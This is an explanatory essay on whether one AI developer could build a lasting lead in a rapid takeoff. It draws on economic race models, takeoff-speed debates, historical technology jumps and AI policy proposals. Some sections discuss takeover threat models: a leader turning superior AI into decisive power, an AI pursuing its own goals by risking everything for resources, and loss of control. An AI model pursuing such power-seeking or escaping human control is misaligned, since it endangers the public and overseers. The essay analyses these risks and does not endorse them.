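So far the follower has always kept trying, but economists have studied when a small lead is enough to make a rival stop. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyzes companies racing for a patent that only the first to finish will get.

Suppose two companies are racing for a patent worth 100, research costs each of them 10 a month, and neither can work faster. The leader needs six more months and the follower seven, and each can see the other's progress. The leader will make a profit of 40, so it will carry on whatever the follower does. The follower knows it will lose, so it gives up at once to save its money. A one-month lead is therefore enough to end the race, and the leader no longer has a competitor pushing it to hurry.

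The follower has a reason to continue if it might leapfrog the leader. This can happen when companies learn about each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower might have moved ahead unnoticed. It can also happen when nobody knows which experiments will succeed. Suppose both companies are equally likely to make the next discovery. If the leader needs one more to win and the follower needs two, the follower wins one race in four. If a single breakthrough would be enough for either company, the follower wins half the time. The follower will stay in the race if its chance of winning is worth more than the cost of continuing.

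Later models treat innovation as a series of steps. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) assume that a follower has to match the leader's technology before it can overtake. Companies tend to do the most research when they are level, because the next step would let one of them escape the competition. A company already well ahead has less to gain from another step, which often allows followers to catch up, although fierce competition can also discourage them by reducing the profit from drawing level. AI that does AI research would favour the leader more than these models do, because each step the leader took would make its next one easier.

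AI development has so far looked more like the races with leapfrogging. The ECI record changed 17 times up to June 2026, and nine of those changes moved it to a different company. Companies cannot see one another's unreleased models, and the results of large training runs are uncertain. A company in second place can also earn money, because customers buy slightly worse models if they are cheaper or better suited to a task.

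A growing capability gap could change this even if the lag stayed the same at first. Customers may accept a three-month-old model that is 4 points worse than the best one, but not one that is 40 points worse. The follower would then lose revenue, and its investors might stop paying for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the reverse for the leader, whose better model brings in more revenue, which buys more compute and data for the next model. In Gan's terms, the follower's research would become slower relative to the leader's, and the lag would grow. Followers with government support are less likely to drop out this way, because a government may fund them for reasons other than profit.

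### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself only if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by about 15 per cent. The estimate assumes that 1 per cent more research effort makes methods 1 per cent more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. It also uses the paper's finding that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold.

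The paper then estimates the actual effect. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models improved by 16 points. When Anthropic later surveyed its engineers, they reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent with each point. According to the paper, even this estimate is too high, partly because people tend to overestimate such gains and partly because labour is only one input to research.

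But the average may hide a recent increase. If engineers' productivity had doubled over the last 4 of those 16 points, the gain would have been about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. The data do not show whether that happened. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

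Companies' own figures show AI doing more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from writing code by hand, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites figures showing that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a test of research decisions in April 2026, Mythos Preview did better than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

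In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In the same month OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

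Spending rose at least as sharply. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI coding agents cost almost nothing in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for this kind of work had grown 100-fold in six months. Spending and code written are inputs to research and don't measure how much faster the models improved.

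AI has had less impressive results in tests of what it can discover on its own. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to improve an already highly optimised version and made only small contributions.

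*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If agents can make only the easy discoveries, they won't give one developer much of a lead, because rivals' agents will probably make the same ones. The harder discoveries, which rivals are less likely to make at the same time, would still depend on people.

Uneven abilities could also stop an acceleration early. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot. Even if AI made the first process free, the total cost would only halve. At the growth rates used earlier, a twofold efficiency advantage amounts to a lead of about three months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts". It also says AI could plausibly get much better at tasks with easily checked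 answers, such as speeding up code, while improving slowly at judgement or at learning in unfamiliar situations. A developer could then be far ahead at optimising its own programs without having a similar lead in most of the work that customers pay for.

### Chips, private models and the size of the gap

If AI that does AI research makes a lead last, the reason may be differences in compute rather than in method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a developer with twice as many chips as an otherwise equal rival can run twice as many of these systems and give each one the same compute for experiments as its rival does. Outsiders might then credit the developer's lead to the methods these systems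 find rather than to its extra chips.

Whether a lead lasts also depends on which feedback loop drives progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish the loop in which AI improves software from those that involve chips. A developer can keep a software improvement to itself, but a better chip usually comes from a manufacturer that supplies several developers. A takeoff driven mainly by software would therefore give a secretive leader its best chance of keeping its lead. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that takeoff would be of this kind if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and that the rapid increase in capabilities would raise the risk of one company or government gaining a decisive advantage.

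Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. OpenAI's rivals have typically taken 108 days to match its record models, which at today's pace is a gap of about 4 points on the ECI. If rivals stayed 108 days behind, the gap would be about 12 points at three times today's pace and 41 points at ten times.

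There is no clear sign yet that AI help with research is widening the lead. OpenAI's average margin stayed close to 3 points between 2024 and mid-2026, when AI was already helping its researchers. But public scores leave out unreleased models, so they may miss the start of a widening gap. Willison guesses that AI spending at OpenAI jumped in late July because staff had begun to use the model that became GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI started to release on 3 September. If he is right, the company used the model for several weeks while no rival could buy or distil it, and a follower with weaker AI would have had to do the same research more slowly.

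## Could one group find a new approach that others cannot match in time?

A new approach to AI could put a small group far ahead, but the group would stay ahead only if it could exploit the approach faster than rivals could learn and rebuild it. After the last two major changes of method, rivals took between a few months and about a year to do this. But those changes improved systems that rivals already knew how to build. Some researchers expect a different paradigm to replace large language models, and think it could take the rest of the field by surprise.

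### A brain-like method on ten chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the strongest case for such a surprise in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered learning method similar to the brain's.

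His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as 100 million repeating units that start out with random connections and all learn in roughly the same way. Because the plan for the whole brain has to fit into the fairly small genome, he infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". With that same design, unmodified, humans worked out farming, science and rocketry on their own. Children who grow up without a grammatical language even create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not.

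Byrnes guesses that the new method could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in a little over three weeks. With each chip rented at $2 an hour, the training would cost about $11,000.

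Byrnes also expects the last stage of research to be short. He allows for 0 to 30 person-years of work, and at most two calendar years, between the method's first impressive result and superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, AI and people do millions of person-years of research over the same stretch. His reason is that language models acquire human knowledge easily by imitating human text, but then have difficulty going beyond it. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the research would go into reaching the level of a skilled person, and the system could then improve further with little additional research.

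The method would therefore look like a minor research topic until shortly before the end, with language models doing everything it can do better. Its inventors would not need customers or large investors, so rivals might have little warning. Byrnes's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's in 2008, doesn't require the AI to improve itself, though Byrnes thinks self-improvement could shorten the process further.

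Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist even though nobody has found it, because useful ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. The Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, may also have a short proof that is hard to find. These examples make a late discovery plausible, but competitors could easily copy a wheeled suitcase once they had seen one.

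Byrnes does not expect his method to be hard to copy either. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known. Many of the researchers he worries about publish their work and code. His scenario depends on the first system becoming overwhelmingly powerful before the others are ready, so the inventor's advantage would come from speed rather than any lasting barrier.

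The figures in this argument are guesses. Byrnes bases the compute estimate on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere, and he says the new paradigm is "probably" 5 to 25 years away. Someone who accepts that the cortex shows a better method is possible can still doubt that the first working version of that method would run on ten chips.

### Why worse versions usually come first

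The best-known opposing argument, made in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), is that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of something first, because it is easier to build. If an AI is powerful enough to take over the world, a slightly worse one should already be extremely valuable. A company could have trained that one six months earlier for half as much and made enormous profits in the meantime. Money and competitors would therefore arrive before anyone had the more powerful version.

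Christiano predicted that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky responded to the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an online discussion. He agreed that earlier versions nearly always exist, but denied that they must be nearly as useful. He argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat a champion, added little to existing technology and still broke the trend in Go. He also argued that nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

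His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, fewer than 1 per cent of the original number are left after 5,000 generations, whereas an average of 1.001 gives almost 150 times the original number. A design change that raises the average by 0.2 per cent therefore makes the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that explodes.

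Yudkowsky also relied on the comparison between chimpanzees and people, as he had against Hanson. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers constantly optimise for it. He argued that if general intelligence is valuable, developers will accept slow or expensive systems to get an early form of it. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the first general systems would be weak, but saw no reason for them to stay weak for years.

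Sudden progress can come with only a small technical lead. Suppose a breakthrough needs 20 insights, and an earlier system with 19 of them does almost nothing. Yudkowsky would then be right that the last insight causes a sudden jump in performance. But whoever built the earlier system is only one insight behind, and can see from the jump that there is something left to find. The lead would be large only if one group had found many of the 20 insights on its own, or if rivals did not recognise how close they were.

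A reader's reply to *Foom & Doom 1* applies Christiano's argument to a brain-like method. The reader argues that the core of today's language models is also simple enough to fit into a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to current systems took many years. Early versions of a new method might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Developers with large clusters could run them first, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. They would probably also combine the new method with language models and human text, which would make it useful earlier and spread the improvement over a longer time.

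The reader also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, the reader estimates that going from a skilled amateur to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. This matters a lot to a group that needs a whole data centre to match a person, but much less to one that needs only ten chips, because 300 times as many is 3,000, which is easy to rent.

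Byrnes saw no good reason why a new method would be held back for years once it was clearly working. He argued that researchers who got stuck could look up how the brain solves the problem in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. But rivals can read the same papers, so whatever makes the last stage quick for the inventor would also make it quick for them.

### How often technology jumps

History gives a rough idea of how common sudden breakthroughs are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures each advance by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and one invention adds 200 units after five years, 100 years of progress arrive in five, so the jump is 95 years.

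The investigation covered 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of them, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump that clearly broke from the earlier trend and equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events caused all of these jumps. On average they accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend.

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts collected inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, offered rewards for suggestions, and then searched for data. Its researchers describe the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a list of 50 technologies instead and estimates that about four, or 8 per cent, had a jump of this size, which its author suspects is still too high.

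Large jumps, including less certain ones, occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. A builder can make one very tall tower by spending more on height, but it is harder to make a product suddenly better at everything customers want. General intelligence seems more like the second kind of goal, though six trends is a small sample.

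In another analysis, AI Impacts considered the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

Two of the 38 trends come from AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. One is the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other is image recognition, where in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main competition by a wide margin. But ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, more than three times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2. A discovery worth three years of progress would fall below the threshold, even though it would transform the competition between AI companies.

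AlexNet was an advance of roughly that size. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition had fallen from about 28 to 26 per cent the year before, and AlexNet cut it to about 16. Three people at the University of Toronto built it and trained it on two gaming chips. It is the closest case in the history of AI to Byrnes's scenario. But the team published its method, Google bought its small company within months, and most of the leading entries in the next year's competition used similar networks.

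### A large jump and a short lead

Byrnes claims both that a new paradigm would be far better than the old one and that whoever found it would stay ahead. The largest jumps in the AI Impacts data show that the first claim can be true without the second. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but the Soviet Union had one four years later. The first intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of its trend, and the United States had its own in service two years after the Soviet test. In 1987 a new superconductor was 140 years ahead of the trend in operating temperature, and another material improved on it the same year.

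The harder an invention is to reproduce, the longer its developer's lead lasts, whereas the size of the initial jump depends on how slow progress was before it. A larger jump may even shorten the lead, because it gives rivals more reason to set aside their own work and reproduce the invention.

Four years would still be a very long lead in AI. But by Byrnes's figures, a rival that learned the new method would not need to build anything comparable to the plutonium industry that delayed the Soviet bomb.

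### What rivals had to work out about the transformer

In June 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer's design, training settings and results, and they released code for it. Eight people wrote the paper. Their best model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat earlier systems at translation by a clear but modest margin.

The transformer had obvious precursors. Since 2014, translation systems had added attention, which lets a model look back at any part of a text, to an older design that read one word at a time. The transformer kept attention and dropped the older design. This fits Christiano's view that worse versions come first.

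Rivals could learn how the transformer worked from Google's paper, but they still had to discover what else it was good for. OpenAI trained one to predict the next word in thousands of books, adapted it to a range of language tasks, and published the result as the first GPT in June 2018, a year after the paper. Two years later OpenAI had GPT-3, and Google was catching up with a company that had built on Google's invention. All eight inventors eventually left Google, several to found AI companies.

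Google published the transformer, so the case does not show how long secrecy would have protected it. Several groups were working on attention at the time, and one of them would probably have tried using attention alone within a few years. Google might also have gained little from secrecy, since it was not the first to recognise the most valuable use of its discovery.

### What OpenAI kept secret about reasoning models

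OpenAI revealed much less about its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think at length before answering, and it published charts showing that the model's results improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. It printed a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but hid the full reasoning from users. It did not explain the training algorithm, the practice problems or how it scored the answers.

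Other developers therefore knew which direction to pursue and what they would likely gain, but had to find a method that worked. Many researchers suspected that OpenAI scored every step of the model's reasoning, or had the model search through a tree of possible next steps. Either approach would have been complicated to build.

DeepSeek showed that neither was necessary. Its researchers gave their existing language model mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of solutions, and the training made the successful ones more likely. The method scores each solution relative to its group:

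score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions, 4 of them correct, and each correct one earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. This training raised DeepSeek's score on a school mathematics competition from 16 to 71 per cent, close to o1's. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried tree search and scoring individual steps, without success.

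DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released a preview of o1. It released the full model, R1, with a description of the method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview. Alibaba and Google released reasoning models between DeepSeek's two releases, and Moonshot published one on the same day as R1. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of having trained on its models' outputs, so R1 may not have been an entirely independent rediscovery. But in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, DeepSeek had already published the scoring formula it later used to train R1.

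Partial secrecy gained OpenAI a few months at most. Its rivals were already close, with strong base models and years of experience in reinforcement learning, and they learned from OpenAI's announcement that the combination worked. After R1, even developers who had made no progress could follow a published method.

Neither case fully tests Byrnes's argument, because both changes kept neural networks trained on huge amounts of human text, and developers could reuse most of what they had. A brain-like method might share so little with language models that the staff of an established company would have to start again. If Byrnes is right that its inventors would not release a product, competitors also could not learn of the method from one.

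### When the rival has ten thousand times as many chips

A small inventor would face companies with vastly more compute. The earlier formula for a lead in methods assumed equal compute. If the inventor's method is k times as efficient, the rival has m times the compute, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g a year, the lead becomes

ln (k / m) / ln g years.

Suppose the inventor has ten chips and the rival has 100,000, or 10,000 times as many. The inventor would still be behind with a method 1,000 times as efficient as the rival's. If the method were 100,000 times as efficient, the inventor would be about ten months ahead at a growth rate of 15-fold a year.

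Byrnes believes that the new method can do things that the old one cannot do at any scale. If so, the formula no longer applies. The rival's chips would be of little use until it learned the method, but a great advantage afterwards. If one training run takes ten chips three weeks, the rival could do 10,000 runs at once and test in those three weeks what an inventor doing one run at a time could test in several centuries. It could also run far more copies of the finished system.

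A large company could also add people. Thirty person-years of research would take a team of ten three years, but 300 researchers would need only about five weeks if they could divide the work perfectly. In practice they would need longer, and the company would first have to realise that the method mattered. Even so, the less work the method requires, the sooner a rival can repeat it.

The inventor can try to buy more chips, but to raise the money it has to show investors that the method works, and investors tend to share what they learn. It could instead sell itself to a large company, as AlexNet's inventors did, but the buyer would then have the lead. The safest way for a group to keep its discovery to itself would be to stay small and say nothing until the system was finished. This would be possible if Byrnes's low estimates of the compute required are right, but a method that needed even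 1 per cent of a frontier company's compute would force the group to reveal its work.

The inventor's best hope is that large companies are slow to change. They have spent heavily on language models and have customers to serve, so their managers may dismiss an odd result from a small laboratory. This kind of delay has happened before, when Google was slow to use the transformer. But a few months of hesitation would be enough only if the new system went from obscure to very powerful in that time.

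### The companies betting on another approach

Several well-funded companies are now looking for new approaches. The most secretive is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. He co-invented AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, without a product or a published result.

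In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that today's models generalise much worse than people and that simply making them larger would not fix this. He had ideas about the missing principle but declined to discuss them. He thought his company had enough compute to test them, because larger competitors use much of theirs to serve customers. He also expected AI companies' strategies to converge as AI became more powerful and it became clearer to everyone what they should do, and he did not predict that his own company would remain an exception.

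Yann LeCun, who in the 1980s developed the type of neural network later used in AlexNet, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He wants to build world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop. His method, called JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next in a video rather than every detail, so the model can ignore things nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

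The best evidence for this approach comes from LeCun's time at Meta. In June 2025 his group released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on only 62 hours of robot data, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is far from general intelligence. Meta published the model and its code, so every competitor can start from the same point. AMI Labs said it would publish research too, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that commercial uses might take years.

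LeCun has long rejected the idea that someone will discover the secret of human-level AI and switch it on. He expects gradual progress, with contributions from many groups. His company is therefore a bet that a new paradigm would be much better, but not that its inventor could keep others from using it.

Other groups are pursuing methods closer to the ones Byrnes has in mind. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is trying to build AI that learns from its own experience rather than from human text. The Thousand Brains Project builds systems modelled on the repeating units of the cortex and publishes its code.

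If ten chips were enough, these companies would lack the right idea, not the money to test it. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would pay for more than 250,000 training runs at $11,000 each. A group with no funding might have the idea first, so the absence of a breakthrough at the famous ventures is only weak evidence against Byrnes, who expects the decisive work to look unimportant until very late.

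## What would a short or a lasting gap mean for a rapid takeoff?

A lead of a few months could decide the outcome of a takeoff that lasts weeks, but would matter much less in one that lasts ten years. Its effect also depends on whether the leader can turn better AI into power before anyone stops it. The length of the lead matters for safety too, because a developer that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

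### The lag compared with the length of the takeoff

The main argument about front-runners comes from chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom asks whether the leading project would finish its takeoff before the next one began. He argues that it almost certainly would in a takeoff of hours, days or weeks, because rivals have usually needed months or years to match a strategic technology. In a takeoff of decades, several projects would probably advance side by side. Between these extremes, he thinks either outcome is possible.

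Suppose a takeoff makes a developer's AI about 1,000 times as capable, in ten doublings of equal length, and the follower is always six months behind. If the takeoff lasts ten years, capability doubles once a year, and the leader's AI is only 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it lasts two years, the leader's AI is almost 6 times as capable. If it lasts three months, the leader finishes with the full thousandfold advantage three months before the follower even starts. Rivals usually take more than three months to match OpenAI's best model, so even that lag would be longer than this takeoff.

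A follower that learns from the leader can shorten the lag, but in a three-month takeoff it would have only weeks to do so. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast takeoff would be. Bostrom's estimate starts from a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise as the AI began to improve itself and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely and did not rule out a slow one, but Grace doubted his argument.

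A front-runner must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States did not try to conquer the world while it alone had atomic bombs. Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained. Few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss to win slightly more than double, but an AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would. This argument applies only to an AI that acts on its own goals. If people stay in control, their usual reasons for restraint still apply.

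### Turning capability into power

Gaining power also takes factories, energy and other people's cooperation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would lead to military domination without manufacturing, minerals, logistics and alliances. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make these unimportant, its owners would have little reason to assume they could still control it.

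Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the "The Free World Must Prevail" chapter of *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He compares a lead of a year or two to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a developer with an excellent drone design would still need someone to manufacture it.

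Some routes to power need less industry. An AI that is good at attacking computer systems could disable an opponent's equipment without building any. A developer could also earn money from its AI and pay existing factories to produce what it needs. These routes would be faster than building a new industry, but banks, suppliers and governments could still refuse to cooperate.

Economic growth is a slower route. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the…* argues that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of global output if growth kept accelerating for long enough. Suppose the leader's output takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on, and a second country follows the same path six months later. After the leader's fifth doubling, it produces nearly nine times as much as the follower, and after the ninth it produces more than 99 per cent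 of their combined output. By then the leader's output would be doubling in less than two days, which no physical economy could plausibly do. Forethought also thinks the leader would outgrow the world only if it tried hard to. A country that sold its AI freely would presumably speed up growth elsewhere.

A developer trying to seize power illegally would also need its employees to cooperate. In a company of several thousand people, some would probably refuse to help or would warn others. This check becomes weaker as AI does more of the work. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman sees two major risks in AI, which are that one person or company holds too much power and that people lose control of the AI.

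### Could rivals or governments stop the leader?

In an essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo paraphrases sceptics who expect coalitions to form against any front-runner. Suppose that nine rivals together have three times the leader's compute and pool everything they know. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, the coalition would do research about 1.7 times as fast as the leader if both had equally good AI.

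That advantage disappears once the leader's AI is much better than the coalition's. In Gan's scenario, AI progress over the whole takeoff makes research with the same compute ten times as fast. By the same formula, a leader ahead by about a quarter of that progress would do research as fast as the whole coalition. The coalition therefore has to form early, when its members are least sure they need it.

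Developers who united against the leader would have to trust one another with their secrets. The second to tenth most powerful countries could probably defeat the most powerful one together, but they seldom unite against it. Some rivals might prefer to join the leader in return for a share of the gains. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire with a small Spanish force and many thousands of local allies, who fought for their own reasons. The leader in AI could likewise divide its opponents instead of overpowering them all.

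Governments can intervene more directly. Large data centres are easy to find and need a great deal of electricity, so a government could send inspectors, cut off the power or take over the project. If it took over, the government itself would gain the advantage, and its citizens and other countries would then have to worry about how it used that advantage. A rival government might resort to sabotage or an attack. Even a mistaken belief that an opponent was about to gain a decisive lead could start a war.

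All of these responses require warning, which public scores may not give, because developers use their best models internally before releasing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier company give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has committed to doing this. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents, so they might also notice an unusually fast internal advance. That would help if the advance happened at a large company, but not if it happened in a small group that nobody had thought to inspect.

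### Three ways a takeoff could begin

The table compares a takeoff with several close rivals, one with a secretive leader, and one that starts with a new paradigm.

| Start of the takeoff | Who could check the leader | Warning | Dangers that grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers share methods and several systems arrive close together | Rivals with similar systems, customers who can switch, and governments | Probably months or years, because weaker versions are already on sale | Rushed safety work, misuse, and accidents at any of several developers |
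| One developer is ahead through secret methods and compute | Its government, employees and suppliers, or a coalition that forms early | Perhaps weeks or months, if outsiders can examine unreleased models | Concentration of power, theft of the model, and attack by a frightened rival state |
| A small group is ahead through a new paradigm | Almost nobody until it reveals its results | Little or none | Loss of control with few people checking the work, sudden power for a few people, and then rapid spread |

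Several close rivals can restrain one another, but each can also cause an accident. If five developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent. None of them could slow down for long without falling behind. Close competition therefore reduces the danger that one winner takes over, but makes an agreement on safety more important.

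A single leader has more time to test its systems, but everyone else has to rely on it to use that time. The leader's advantage also depends on security, since theft of its model could leave two equal developers racing each other.

The third case could combine the dangers of the other two. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, the first group might have only a short time before others followed. It could use its system to stop them, which would require enormous power, or let the technology spread to people who might be less careful.

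### How much time a lead buys for safety

Amodei wants to slow AI progress so that safety work can keep up. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

His limit is easy to calculate if the follower keeps its pace. Suppose the leader is 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and the follower is seven months behind. The leader can take up to 19 months and still get there first, so its lead gives it at most seven extra months for safety work, well short of what Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China, the third step of his plan, or from something else that slowed Chinese developers.

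If American AI developers slow down, Chinese developers may slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another and so faces less wind. It puts them about six or seven months behind now, and 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers. The analysis builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American companies' advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months and that distillation lets Chinese developers close half of it. The evidence that distillation has this large an effect is thin, and comes partly from DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1.

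How the United States slowed down would also matter. A cap on research compute would shrink American companies' lead, though ChinaTalk says it probably would not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for six months might barely reduce the lead, because Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from. Such a delay would give the leading company more time to test a model before the public gets it, but it would do little to prevent a takeoff inside the company, because it doesn't slow internal progress.

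Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is a lead in compute of about nine to one, not a lead of a few months in research. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. By the same reasoning, it could match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. He concedes that the lead in models is worth little if China can steal them, and sees slower development as a chance to improve security.

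In Gan's model, a leader stays ahead if it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. To do that, the leader needs to put less than 1 per cent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The figure is this low because Gan assumes that the follower, with equally good AI, does research at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. If the follower could do research at half the leader's full speed, the leader would need about 12.5 per cent.

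However, staying ahead doesn't guarantee safety. In Gan's model, some rules that make the leader safer increase the total risk because they slow the leader down late in the takeoff. The follower, which Gan assumes is less careful, can then catch up when both systems are already very capable.

### When is a lead large enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she examined seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better. She thinks that fear of China now depends only partly on the gap between American and Chinese models. People point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice as large as America's, but Chinese developers are short of advanced chips rather than electricity. If no lead feels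 sufficient, people can always argue against slowing down by saying that the United States must get ahead first.

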